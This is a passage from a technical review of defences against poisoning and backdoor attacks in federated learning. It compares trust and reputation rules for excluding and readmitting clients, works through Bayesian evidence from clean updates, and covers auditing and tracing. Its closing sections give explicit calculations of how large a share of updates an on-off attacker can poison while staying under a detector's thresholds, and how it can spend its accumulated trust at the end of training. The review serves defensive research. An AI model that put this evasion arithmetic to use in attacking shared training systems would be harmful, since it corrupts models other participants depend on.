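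The system gives more weight to whichever measures have moved furthest from their usual values. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues give the example of a node whose neighbour began sending poisoned models in round 7. Similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.42 and the score for changed parameters fell from 0.75 to 0.33, while the two communication measures stayed normal, so the combined weight of the two model measures rose from 46% to 79%. Multiplying out the published figures gives an overall score of 0.85 in round 6, 0.48 in round 7 and 0.43 in round 8. With the round 6 weights, the round 7 score would have been 0.64, still above the threshold.

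How fast the neighbour could return depends on how much weight its past reputation has. Suppose the latest score and the previous reputation count for half each. Two poisoned rounds then lower the neighbour's reputation from 0.85 to 0.67 in round 7 and 0.55 in round 8, when the node first discards its model. If the neighbour behaves normally in round 9 and scores 0.85, its reputation rises to 0.70, so one clean round is enough for the node to accept its model again.

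Marroqui Penalva and colleagues came closer than most to testing return, because in some runs the attackers poisoned only every second or third round. In those runs, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.680 and 0.688 with the reputation system and 0.683 in both cases without it. The system made no real difference, but the attacks did little damage even without it. By comparison, the score without the system was 0.361 when attackers poisoned every round from round 7 on. The intermittent runs therefore don't show whether it is safe to let nodes that attack this way back in. The comparisons are also rough, since the scores with the system come from round 8 and those without it from round 11.

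In another test, between 30% and 60% of the nodes flooded the network with messages from the first round onward. Their average reputation was between 0.29 and 0.33 in round 2. By round 6 it had fallen in one of the four runs and risen in the other three, reaching 0.39 in one of them, even though the flooding continued. This is possibly because the message score compares a node with the whole network's traffic in the previous round, which the flood had already raised. None of the attackers came near 0.6, but the rise suggests that when clients are judged against their peers, attackers numerous enough to change what counts as normal may recover their scores without changing their behaviour.

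### Penalties for everyone in a bad round

All of these rules depend on identifying which client sent a bad update. Under secure aggregation the server can't see individual updates, so FPP, the system in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2024), evaluates whole rounds. Every client starts with a reputation of 1. In each round the server draws a random group of clients, favoring those with better reputations, and asks each to report the current model's loss on its own data. The clients with the highest losses then train.

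The reported losses also serve as a test of the previous round. If their average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server goes back to the approved model and penalises everyone who trained in the previous round. Otherwise it approves the new model and rewards them:

$$\rho \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.85\,\rho & \text{after a bad round}\\ \min(1,\; 1.2\,\rho) & \text{after a good round}\end{cases}$$

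Here $\rho$ is a client's reputation. An honest client that trains alongside an attacker drops to 0.85, and its next good round takes it back to 1, since 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02. An attacker that poisons every round it joins falls to 0.44 after five bad rounds and 0.20 after ten. Reputation affects only a client's chance of selection. All selected clients have the same weight, and even a very low reputation never excludes a client completely.

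The reward is large enough that an honest client's reputation tends to rise as long as fewer than 53% of its rounds are bad. Assumpcao and Villas ran their tests with 12 clients, of which nine reported losses and six trained. With one attacker and purely random selection, an honest client would share 45% of its rounds with the attacker, which is slightly below the threshold, so its reputation would tend to rise. With two attackers, it would share 73% of its rounds with at least one of them, and its reputation would tend to fall. The attackers' reputations would fall faster, however, and because selection depends on relative reputation, the rule could still favour the honest clients.

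A small federation can leave out only a few clients at a time. Drawing nine of 12 clients leaves out three, so if there were four attackers, at least one would be in every group, however low its reputation. That attacker could then claim a high loss to be chosen for training. If the true loss hasn't changed and the other eight clients report it honestly, the attacker could also push the average over the limit by reporting more than 3.25 times the true value. The server would then throw away a good round and penalise the honest clients who trained in it.

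In the published test, one attacker sent random noise while 11 honest clients trained on synthetic data. FPP reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without an attacker, while plain averaging failed. The combination of rollback and reputations therefore worked against a crude attack, but the test didn't measure their effects separately, so the value of restoring reputations is still unknown.

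### Suspension, then probation

The most explicit rules for return come from Shrestha (2026), in *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems*. The policy is a theoretical design without experiments, but it sets out what happens to a client at each level of trust:

| Trust score | Status | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | Full member | Every round, if there is room |
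| 0.25 to 0.40 | Probation | At most every second round |
| Below 0.25 | Suspended | None for two rounds, then probation |

The server accepts an update only if it doesn't lower validation accuracy and is similar enough to the other updates. It then gives more weight to accepted updates from more trusted clients. A client on probation receives at most half the reward it would otherwise earn.

Repeated failures carry a separate penalty. Each client pays a deposit when it registers, and each rejected update counts as a strike. A client that gets two strikes within five rounds loses 10% of its deposit and is suspended for two rounds. Its trust then can't go above 0.60 for five rounds.

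Honest clients could receive this penalty fairly often. If errors are independent, the chance of at least two rejections in five updates is 8% at a false-flag rate of 9.7%, and 33% at a rate of 23.1%. The rate could be higher for clients with unusual data, because an honest update from such a client can lower validation accuracy by itself. Shrestha and Joshi later replaced that part of the test for this reason.

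A client regains trust through what Shrestha calls bounded growth:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \eta\,(T_{\max} - T_t)\,\Delta_t$$

Here $T_{\max}$ is the highest possible trust, $\Delta_t$ measures the client's recent improvement on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ is the recovery rate. Each step closes a fraction of the gap between the client's current trust and the maximum. Shrestha doesn't set a recovery rate, but the follow-up with Joshi uses 0.10.

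A client suspended with a trust score just under 0.25 needs three accepted updates to pass 0.40, even if it improves as much as possible each time ($\Delta_t = 1$). Each such update closes a tenth of the gap between the client's trust and the maximum of 1, so trust rises to 0.325, then 0.393, then 0.453. The client sits out rounds 1 and 2, trains in rounds 3, 5 and 7, and is a full member again in round 8. The design also lowers the trust of inactive clients, but at the follow-up's rate of 2% per idle round, three updates are still enough.

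That is the fastest possible return. If improvement is half the maximum, the client needs five accepted updates and regains full membership in round 12. At a quarter of the maximum, it needs nine and waits until round 20.

The formula rewards improvement, so if an honest client's updates were fine all along, $\Delta_t$ stays near zero and the client's trust hardly moves. An attacker that switches from poisoned to honest updates shows a large improvement, at least at first. If bounded growth were the only way to regain trust, it would favour the attacker over the wrongly flagged client.

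The 0.60 cap doesn't slow this return, because it expires long before the client's trust gets that high. The cap has more effect on a client with high trust that suddenly fails two tests. If the client's trust was 0.90, the cap reduces its weight by about a third before rescaling, but 0.60 is still well above the threshold for full membership.

### How one good update restores trust

The February design leaves open how bounded growth fits together with the main trust score, which is a weighted sum of accuracy, consistency, data quality and participation. Shrestha and Joshi settled this in October 2026, when they turned the design into a working system. Their formula first calculates a base score for each client that takes part in a round:

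$$B = 0.40A + 0.20C + 0.30D + 0.10U$$

$A$ compares the update's effect on validation accuracy with that of the other updates in the round. It ranges from about 0 to 1, and the median update gets 0.5. $D$ is the quality score from the screening test, where the pass mark is 0.55. $C$ is a moving average of the client's past values of $A$, with a 20% weight on the latest value and rejected updates counted as zero. $U$ is the share of the last ten rounds in which the server selected the client.

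The final trust score adds a bonus for improvement:

$$T = B + 0.10\,(1-B)\,\max(0,\; A - \bar{A})$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the client's recent average of $A$. If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the server moves it to the nearest end.

This formula doesn't include the client's previous trust score. $A$ and $D$ depend only on the current round and make up 70% of the base score. Past rounds affect the score mainly through $C$, which makes up 20%. Bounded growth was supposed to govern the whole recovery, but it is only a small bonus added to a score that the server recalculates each time.

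To see how quickly a client can return, take an attacker with about the worst possible record. Its recent values of $A$ and its consistency are zero, and it hasn't taken part in the last ten rounds except to have its updates rejected too rarely to matter for $U$. It now trains honestly once and sends an update of median usefulness that only just passes the quality test:

| Part of the score | Calculation | Contribution |
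|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, $A$ | 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Consistency, $C$ | 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Quality, $D$ | 0.30 × 0.55 | 0.165 |
| Participation, $U$ | 0.10 × 0 | 0.000 |
| Bonus for improvement | 0.10 × 0.615 × 0.50 | 0.031 |
| **Trust** | | **0.416** |

Attackers' trust ended at about 0.03 in Shrestha and Joshi's experiment, but one accepted update would have been enough to raise it above the 0.40 threshold for full membership. If a client with a steady record of median updates had sent the same update, and the server had selected it in two of the last ten rounds, its trust would be 0.485, about 0.07 higher than that of a client with an entire history of attacks.

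Under the February policy, this formula would halve the wait for full membership. The client would sit out rounds 1 and 2, send one honest update in round 3, and become a full member in round 4 instead of round 8.

An honest client with unusual data could find it much harder to leave probation. Suppose its updates always pass the tests but are less useful than the median on the server's validation images, with $A = 0.30$ and $D = 0.55$. Its consistency also settles at 0.30, and it gets no bonus because it isn't improving. Even if it takes part in every second round, its trust is 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.165 + 0.05 = 0.395. Although the attacker got out after one rejected update, this client would stay on probation for as long as training lasted without ever having an update rejected.

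Shrestha and Joshi didn't test any of this. They selected clients at random, regardless of trust, and left admission and probation for future work. Their attackers never stopped poisoning, so none tried to return. The thresholds of 0.40 and 0.25 predate the new formula, and nobody has shown that they suit it. Honest clients' trust settled near 0.48, so the cap of 0.60 would rarely affect a returning client. That level is also close enough to the 0.40 threshold that a bad round could put an honest client below it.

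### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule would treat a client that starts behaving well after being flagged. The two rows for the staged policy assume the client was suspended with a trust score just under 0.25.

| Rule | Memory | Speed of return | Weight on return | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL-LTD | Rounds left on the countdown | On the $M$th clean round | Full | Countdown restarts at $M$ |
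| FedTrident | Rating from 0 to 1 and current run of flags | Next clean update, but never after a blacklisting | Full | Penalty grows with each flag in a row, then a permanent ban |
| DROP, zero rule | Penalty score with no credit below zero | $p/r$ clean updates for each flag | Full | Penalties add up, with an optional permanent ban |
| RepuNet | Weighted average of past and current scores | When reputation reaches 0.6, possibly after one clean round | Proportional to reputation | Extra penalty for repeated flooding, but no ban |
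| FPP | Reputation from 0 to 1 | One good round makes up for one bad round | Full if selected | Chance of selection shrinks with each bad round |
| Shrestha's staged policy, bounded growth alone | Trust score and strikes in the last five rounds | Round 8 at the earliest | Increases with trust | Two strikes in five rounds cost 10% of the deposit and a two-round suspension |
| Staged policy with Shrestha and Joshi's formula | Mostly the current round, plus strikes | Round 4 | Increases with trust | Same as above |

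## How much good behaviour shows that a client is benign?

The rules in the previous section all give credit for clean updates, but the amount of credit is mostly a guess. In FedTrident, for example, Liu and Papadimitratos simply chose numbers that let three clean updates make up for one flag. A less arbitrary approach is to use statistical inference to estimate the probability that the client is benign, given its record. That probability depends heavily on what an attacker would have done in the same rounds.

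### Counting good and bad updates

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) built an early version of this, called Adaptive Federated Averaging, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*. The server first sorts each round's updates into good and bad. It averages the updates, measures each one's cosine similarity to the average, and finds the median similarity. It then discards any update whose similarity is more than two standard deviations from the median, on the same side as the mean similarity. It repeats this with a wider limit each time until there is nothing more to discard.

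The method assumes that each client has some unknown good-update rate, which is the probability that its next update will be good. Before the server has seen any updates, it describes this rate with a Beta(3,3) distribution, a hump between 0 and 1 centred on 0.5. After $g$ good updates and $b$ bad ones, the distribution becomes Beta($3+g$, $3+b$), as if every client had started with three of each. The mean of this distribution scales the client's weight in the average. The server blocks the client permanently once

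$$\Pr(\text{rate} \le 0.5 \mid g, b) > 0.95$$

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with 10 or 100 clients holding equal shares of the data. In the runs with attacks or faults, 30% of the clients were bad. The server blocked every client that sent random perturbations, nearly always in about five rounds. It also blocked all label flippers except 10% of those in the ten-client test on CIFAR-10.

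A third group of clients trained honestly on inputs corrupted by heavy noise. The server blocked all of them on three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it blocked only 20% in the smaller federation and 2.7% in the larger one, after an average of 33 and 84 rounds respectively. Leaving the noisy clients in did no measurable harm. With ten clients, the test error was 31.6%, compared with 31.9% when all the data were clean, and plain averaging performed equally well.

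The published blocking rates cover only the bad clients, so they don't show how many honest clients the server blocked. The rule tolerates scattered false flags. If a detector flagged an honest client at random 23.1% of the time, the higher of the two rates that Shrestha and Joshi measured, the server would have a less than one in a thousand chance of ever blocking that client. A ban at the first flag would block almost every such client within 20 updates.

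### How many good updates should lift a block?

According to the paper, blocking a client takes at least five rounds. But the formula gives 0.945 after five straight bad updates, just below the threshold, and 0.967 after six, so blocking would take at least six rounds. The two counts would agree if the paper numbers the first round as zero.

Adaptive Federated Averaging never lifts a block, because the server stops selecting the client. Suppose the server instead kept scoring a blocked client's updates without using them, and lifted the block as soon as the probability fell back to 0.95:

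| Bad updates | Good updates since | Probability that the rate is at most 0.5 | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.945 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 0.967 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.927 | No |
| 20 | 10 | 0.955 | Yes |
| 20 | 11 | 0.934 | No |

A single good update would bring back a client that had sent six bad ones and nothing else. One more bad update would block it again, and it could go back and forth like this for a long time. After 20 bad updates, the client would need 11 good ones to return.

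The server blocks a client when the probability that the client is bad is very high, but would readmit it as soon as that probability falls slightly. After six bad updates and one good one, the client's expected good-update rate is still only 31%. Readmission should require positive evidence that the client is good, so its threshold should be stricter than the one for exclusion. For example, the server could block a client when the probability rises above 0.95 and readmit it only when the probability falls below 0.05. The client would then need 15 good updates after six bad ones, or 33 after 20. A readmission threshold of 0.5 would be a compromise, requiring as many good updates as bad.

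Another weakness is that the score doesn't depend on the order of the updates, and separate thresholds don't fix this. Suppose a client sends 20 bad updates because of a broken camera, then 20 good ones after a repair. It gets the same score as a client that alternated between 20 good and 20 bad updates, although the repaired client is much more likely to send a good update next. Similarly, a client that had sent 50 good updates would have to send 69 bad ones in a row before the server blocked it. The server would still drop each update that it recognised as bad.

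### Why waiting can't expose a patient attacker

Better thresholds still leave the question of what a good update proves. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{benign})}{P(\text{malicious})}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{benign})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{malicious})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a benign client and a malicious one would produce the same record. A ratio of 10 makes the odds that the client is benign ten times higher, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

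Suppose a malicious client would poison a fraction $a$ of its updates at random and otherwise send exactly what an honest client would. The likelihood ratio for one update that passes the detector is

$$\frac{1-q}{(1-a)(1-q)+a(1-d)}$$

where $q$ is the false-flag rate and $d$ is the detection rate. With the rates that Shrestha and Joshi measured under moderate heterogeneity ($q$ = 9.7% and $d$ = 95.8%), a clean update from a client that would otherwise attack every time ($a=1$) multiplies the odds by about 22. Two clean updates multiply them by more than 450, if the detector's errors are independent. But if the attacker poisons only one update in ten, each clean update multiplies the odds by just 1.1, and ten in a row by 2.7. If the attacker is waiting to be readmitted, $a$ is zero during the waiting period and the ratio is exactly 1.

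In practice, the server doesn't know which kind of attacker it may be facing. Suppose it thinks an excluded client has a 50% chance of being benign, a 40% chance of being an attacker that poisons every update, and a 10% chance of being an attacker that will behave until it returns. Clean updates change these probabilities as follows:

| Clean updates in a row | Benign | Attacks every time | Waiting |
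|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 80.8% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 0.1% | 16.6% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |

The first two updates provide almost all the useful evidence. After that, the probability that the client is benign stays at about 83%, however long the server waits. The probability that it is a waiting attacker has gone up, because the clean updates have ruled out the other explanation for the original flag.

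A longer probation therefore doesn't make the server any surer that a client isn't waiting to attack. It can still delay the attack and make the attacker do honest work in the meantime.

Good behaviour still helps clear clients that had a temporary fault, because after a repair they send clean updates that a constant attacker could rarely match. It can also clear a client with unusual data if the detector passes that client reasonably often. At the rates above, one flag divides the odds that a client is benign by about 10 and one clean update multiplies them by 22, so even a client flagged half the time gradually looks more benign. But if the detector flags an honest client 97% of the time, the client's record looks just like a constant attacker's, and clearing it requires a different test.

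### Checking again before excluding anyone

One way to help honest clients is to avoid excluding them in the first place. Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, presented a two-stage detector called CustodianFL in February 2026. In the first stage, the server compares each client's model with the last shared model and with the client's own earlier model. If any cosine similarity is below a threshold, the server starts the second stage but doesn't remove anything yet. In the second stage, it measures every model's distance from the last shared model and removes those whose distance exceeds

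$$\mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in that round.

Han and colleagues assume that at least half of the clients are benign and that the distances roughly follow a normal distribution. The second stage applies the 3σ rule, under which a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is very rare. But they set the default limit at only half a standard deviation above the mean ($\lambda = 0.5$), after finding that this worked best when 40% of the clients were malicious. If all the clients are honest and their distances follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the distances will be above this limit. The paper's theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 70% at this setting.

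An example shows why the low limit did well in the test. Suppose six honest models are at a distance of 1 from the shared model and four malicious ones are at a distance of 10. The malicious models raise the mean to 4.6 and the standard deviation to about 4.6, so a limit of two standard deviations above the mean would be 13.9 and would miss all four. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is 6.9 and catches them all. The low limit suits rounds with many attackers, but it would flag honest clients whenever the first stage raised a false alarm in a round without attackers. With the similarity threshold at 0.5, the first stage was right about whether an attack was present at least 93% of the time.

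The second stage protects honest clients only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent stages each flagged 9.7% of honest updates, only 0.9% would be flagged by both. If they flagged the same updates, the rate would still be 9.7%. CustodianFL's two stages both measure how far a model has moved from a reference, so a client with unusual data could easily fail both. The second stage also doesn't help expose a waiting attacker, which passes both.

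The system also lets clients check that the server followed its own rules. The server publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the inputs. Generating a proof took between 33 and 100 seconds, depending on the model, even though the calculation used only one layer of each model. Verifying it took 3 milliseconds. The proof could help a client that suspects the server of excluding it arbitrarily, but not one whose honest update broke the rules.

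### Testing how a client responds

The server can also stop relying on whatever clients happen to send, and test them. RECESS, a defence from 2023 by Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, does this with a fake training step. The server takes the client's previous update, rescales it to length 1, changes its direction slightly, and returns it to the client as if it were the average of everyone's updates. The client trains from there and sends back a response. The server scores its abnormality as

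$$-\frac{S}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity between the test update and the response, and $\lVert u \rVert$ is the length of the response.

The idea is that an honest client keeps moving towards its own data, so its response should point in roughly the same direction as the test. An attacker that calculates its updates to oppose everyone else's should respond less consistently. This helps clients with unusual data, because the server compares each client with that client's earlier behaviour instead of with the majority.

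The formula was meant to penalise long malicious updates more, but when the response points away from the test, $S$ is negative and a longer response gets a lower abnormality score. With $S = -0.5$, a response of length 1 scores 0.5, while one of length 10 scores only 0.05.

In the main experiments, a fifth of the clients were attackers trying to make the model worse overall. On CIFAR-10, RECESS reached 65.5% accuracy with no attack and 62.0% under one strong attack, compared with 52.3% for FLTrust under the same attack. Yan and colleagues also tried an attacker that estimates whether it is being tested and poisons only when it judges that it isn't. In one such experiment, on handwritten characters, accuracy was 34.6% at the lowest testing frequency and 80.1% at the highest. Frequent testing can therefore defeat this evasion, but the shared model doesn't improve during a test round.

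RECESS is stricter about return than about exclusion. It lowers a client's trust as soon as it detects an anomaly and raises it only after a long run of good rounds, such as ten in a row. Honest clients also have to complete that run, and they would take as long as an attacker that behaved perfectly while it waited. If the false-flag rate were 9.7%, either would need 18 rounds on average to get ten consecutive passes. At 23.1%, either would need about 56.

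Yan and colleagues discuss attackers that build up trust before attacking. They argue that later training would repair the damage from occasional poisoning, and that many clients take part too briefly for an attacker to benefit from waiting. They didn't measure either effect for this strategy, and their experiments covered only untargeted poisoning. Brief participation is also a problem for the defence, because a client that takes part once can't earn trust through ten good rounds.

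### Auditing the training itself

An audit can give the server evidence that it couldn't get from updates alone. *TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) combines unreliable audits that need few resources with a more intensive one. The unreliable audit examines a client's model and gives the wrong verdict with a known probability. The server uses Bayes' rule to combine the verdicts, keeping a probability for every possible set of malicious clients. With five clients there are 32 such sets, including the empty one. Once any set's probability passes a threshold, the server pauses training and runs the intensive audit on the suspects before removing anyone.

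If the lightweight audit were wrong 20% of the time, each verdict would change the odds that a client is honest by a factor of four, so three "honest" verdicts in a row would multiply those odds by 64. This assumes that the audits' errors are independent. If an audit gives the wrong verdict because the client's data are unusual, repeat audits will probably give the same wrong verdict, and each one will move the server's estimate further from the truth.

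In the more demanding audit, the client uploads a record of its training and the server reruns the training. Su and colleagues base this step on a scheme that also requires the original training data. Asking for that data defeats much of the purpose of federated learning. Hospitals might let a trusted auditor rerun the training on their own premises, but it's hard to imagine millions of phone users doing the same.

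Auditing the round that led to the flag could separate many cases that good behaviour can't. It would show whether a client trained as instructed or edited its update afterwards. It could also clear an honest client with unusual data, if the auditor inspected the data and found them genuine. Rerunning the training isn't enough by itself, because a label flipper trains correctly on false labels, so the rerun would reproduce its update exactly. And if the auditor checks only a recent round, a patient attacker that trained honestly in that round will pass.

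The evidence for the full system comes from a small simulation of five clients with 100 data samples each. Su and colleagues counted a test as an error if the audits classed an honest client as malicious or missed a malicious one. The error rate was below 10% with both kinds of audit and between 35% and 40% with low-overhead audits alone. When one client in five was malicious, the total overhead was 53% lower than running the high-overhead audit on every client. When four in five were malicious, auditing every client this way took slightly less overhead than the full system.

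The model assumes that a malicious client stays malicious throughout training. This simplifies the calculation but doesn't account for clients that are repaired. If the lightweight audits correctly gave ten "malicious" verdicts before a repair, ten "honest" verdicts afterwards would only return the odds to their starting value.

### Letting a client's state change

A server can allow for repairs by treating each client as having a hidden state, benign or malicious, that may change between rounds. Suppose a benign client has a 1% chance per round of becoming malicious, and a malicious one has a 5% chance of being cleaned up. At the same detection rates as before, a client with 20 flags in a row would have a 56% probability of being benign after one clean update and 97% after two. The old flags hardly matter because the client could have been repaired since. This is sensible for broken cameras,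 but it would also let an attacker back in after two honest updates.

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, tried a version of belief tracking with a learned policy on top. For each client, the server measures the direction and size of the update and its effect on accuracy on a validation set. It uses these to update its belief about whether the client is benign or malicious. A deep Q-network, which is a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions pay off in the long run, then decides whether to raise, lower or hold the client's trust. Trust changes according to

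$$T_{t+1} = T_t\,(1 - 0.3A + 0.2C)$$

where $A$ measures how anomalous the update is and $C$ how much it contributes. If both range from 0 to 1, the worst possible update cuts trust by 30% and the best raises it by 20%, so it takes about two of the best to undo one of the worst.

In a test with ten clients on CIFAR-10, the detector was barely better than chance at identifying attackers. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random benign one, was 0.53, and chance would give 0.5. The backdoor succeeded 41% of the time. In the run that Palit reports round by round, the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% in the first round to 43% in the last, while the ROC-AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The learned policy reached 61% accuracy on clean images, while the three alternatives stayed near 16%, but this is weak evidence that it trusted the right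 clients.

The belief formula does not allow for clients changing between benign and malicious, but the simulation reassigned the malicious clients each round, which may partly explain the weak detection. The method's most useful signal also requires the validation set, and without that signal the ROC-AUC was 0.48. An operator would have to simulate attacks to train the policy, because training requires knowing which clients are malicious and how often the backdoor works. All three signals require access to individual updates, although Palit presents the approach as suitable for secure aggregation.

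### Tracing a known error to its source

A patient attacker stops looking honest once it attacks, and the server can use this if it keeps records. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe a method called FLForensics that starts after deployment, when someone has found an input on which the attacker made the model fail. The server works out how much each client's past updates pushed the model towards that error. Client $i$'s influence score is

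$$s_i = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)\cdot u_{i,t}$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the wrong label that the model gives it, and $\ell$ is the loss for that combination. The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part, $w_t$ is the shared model, $u_{i,t}$ is the client's update and $\eta_t$ is the server's learning rate. A high score means that the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

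An honest client can have a high score too. If the backdoor makes the model call green cars birds, a client with thousands of bird photographs will also push the model towards "bird". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score with the same label and an unrelated input, such as random pixels. The honest client tends to push that input towards "bird" as well, but the attacker mainly affects inputs that carry the trigger. The server groups clients by their two scores and identifies those with a large effect on the known error but a relatively small effect on the unrelated input.

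In the main tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious. Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics classified at least 95% of clients correctly, and all of them in most cases. In the three tests on CIFAR-10, the server accused between 11% and 13% of honest clients when it used only the score from the known error, and none when it also used the score from the unrelated input.

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers that behaved honestly in some rounds:

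| How often the attackers poisoned | Attackers missed | Honest clients accused | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Every fifth round | 0% | 0% | 73.0% |
| Every tenth round | 0% | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| At random, half of rounds | 10% | 1.3% | 54.5% |
| At random, a fifth of rounds | 35% | 1.3% | 20.0% |

They conclude that an attacker can avoid detection only by making its attack less effective. The results mostly support this, although a 20% success rate could still be serious in some applications. The tests with random attacks are fairer than those with regular attack schedules, whose results may depend on timing. The server saved updates every tenth round, so if the saving and attack schedules started together, the attackers were active in every saved round of the regular tests.

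For readmission, tracing is most useful when the operator has an error to investigate. It can point to an attacker that passed every earlier check, and it can support the return of a client that had no part in the error. It can't rule out an attack that nobody has discovered yet or that the client hasn't started. It also doesn't work for untargeted poisoning, where no particular input reveals the attacker's aim. Tracing needed between 3 and 22 gigabytes of storage in the tests, which a data centre could easily provide. Keeping every client's updates is a bigger drawback, because it rules out ordinary secure aggregation and gives anyone who later breaks into the server a store of private information.

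## How far can an attacker get by behaving well between attacks?

An attacker can poison some of its updates and still avoid exclusion, because any rule that keeps honest clients in must tolerate a few flags. At the detection rates Shrestha and Joshi measured under moderate heterogeneity, a fairly strict trust score would let an attacker poison about one update in eight indefinitely, though the detector would catch nearly all of those. An attacker gains much more by making its poisoned updates harder to detect than by timing them well.

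In an on-off attack, a client alternates honest and poisoned updates so that the server's trust in it recovers between attacks. Unlike the waiting attacker in the previous section, which gives the server no evidence until it returns, an on-off attacker risks a flag with each poisoned update. Its success therefore depends on whether flags build up faster than the rule clears them.

### Trust scores before federated learning

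Peer-to-peer networks, sensor networks and ad hoc networks (where devices relay each other's messages without fixed infrastructure) used trust scores long before federated learning did, because their devices depend on others that may be faulty or hostile. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *Attacks on trust evaluation in distributed networks*, described several ways to corrupt such scores and simulated defences for ad hoc networks. For sensor networks, *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes captured nodes that switch between good and bad behaviour so that they stay trusted. It proposes counting a node's past misbehaviour against its current trust.

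*Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) comes closest to the problem of readmission. It studies redemption schemes, which let a node that has lost trust earn it back, and finds vulnerabilities in existing ones. It then simulates a scheme meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malicious behavior.

In another variant, a node behaves well towards one neighbour and badly towards another, so that a third receives contradictory reports about it. *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks on Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* found that this could greatly distort trust scores among cooperating intrusion detectors. Federations without a server could have the same weakness if nodes use their neighbours' opinions, as RepuNet allows.

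A server cannot check a model update as simply as it could check whether a relayed message arrived. In federated learning, the detector's error rates therefore determine how much harm an on-off attacker can do without being caught.

### How much poisoning does a score allow?

Suppose a client's score rises by $u$ after each update that the detector passes and falls by $v$ after each one that it flags. If the detector flags a share $f$ of the client's updates, the score changes on average by $u(1-f) - vf$ per update. It holds steady when

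$$f = \frac{u}{u+v}$$

A client gains trust over time if its flag rate is below the break-even rate and loses trust if it is above. An honest client's flag rate is $q$, so it survives in the long run only if $q$ is below the break-even rate.

If an attacker poisons a random share $a$ of its updates and the rest look like any honest client's, its flag rate is $(1-a)q + ad$. Setting this equal to the break-even rate gives the largest share that it can poison without losing trust:

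$$a_{\max} = \frac{\frac{u}{u+v} - q}{d - q}$$

An attacker that can see its own score might attack only when the score is high. This protects it from being excluded through bad luck but doesn't increase how often it can attack in the long run, because it still needs $v/u$ clean updates to make up for each flag.

Under a rule with $v = 4u$, one flag cancels four clean updates, so the break-even rate is 20%. At Shrestha and Joshi's rates for moderate heterogeneity ($q$ = 9.7% and $d$ = 95.8%), honest clients gain trust, and an attacker can poison (0.200 − 0.097) / (0.958 − 0.097), or about 12%, of its updates. This is less than the 20% it could poison with a perfect detector, because the detector also flags some of the attacker's honest updates and those flags count toward the 20% limit.

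With severe heterogeneity, the false-flag rate of 23.1% is above the break-even rate, so the same rule would gradually drive honest clients out. Softening the rule to $v = 2u$ raises the break-even rate to 33% and keeps them in. With the 88.6% detection rate for that case, an attacker can then poison about 16% of its updates and stay in.

Few of these poisoned updates would reach the model if the server also dropped every flagged update. The attackers in Shrestha and Joshi's experiment sent about 200 updates. With moderate heterogeneity and $v = 4u$, they could poison 24 of the 200, and the detector would miss one, compared with about eight if the server kept no scores and they poisoned all 200. With severe heterogeneity and $v = 2u$, the detector would miss between three and four, compared with 23 without scores. A score therefore adds useful protection to a good detector, even against attackers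 that know the rule.

### When the detector misses more

Shrestha and Joshi measured $d$ on attackers that flipped labels in every update and made no attempt to hide. An attacker that makes smaller changes will have a lower detection rate. In the tests of DROPlet, for example, halving the share of poisoned data defeated the clustering. The next table shows what the attackers could do with their 200 updates as the detection rate falls, with $q$ held at 9.7% and $v = 4u$.

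| Detection rate, $d$ | Share they can poison | Poisoned updates sent | Poisoned updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.8% | 12% | 24 | 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 41 | 16 |
| 30% | 51% | 101 | 71 |
| 20% | 100% | 200 | 160 |

Once the detection rate is no higher than the break-even rate, the attackers can poison every update without losing trust, so they no longer need to alternate between attacking and behaving well. Each small step does less damage than a large one, but the score doesn't stop the damage from adding up.

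The formula also assumes that flags are independent and that $q$ is the same for every client. With $v = 4u$, a client flagged 30% of the time because of its unusual data would be driven out, even if honest clients were flagged 9.7% of the time on average. An attacker could lower its own $q$ by skipping honest training between attacks and sending updates close to what it expects from the other clients. If the detector never flagged these updates, the attacker could poison 21% of its updates instead of 12%.

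Finally, the formula describes the long run, but an attacker can use up its accumulated trust all at once. Suppose a client has the maximum score of 1.00, each flag lowers the score by 0.20, and the server excludes clients whose score is below 0.40. The client can take three flags in a row and stay in. If it starts attacking in the last few rounds of training, it loses nothing by being excluded after the fourth flag.

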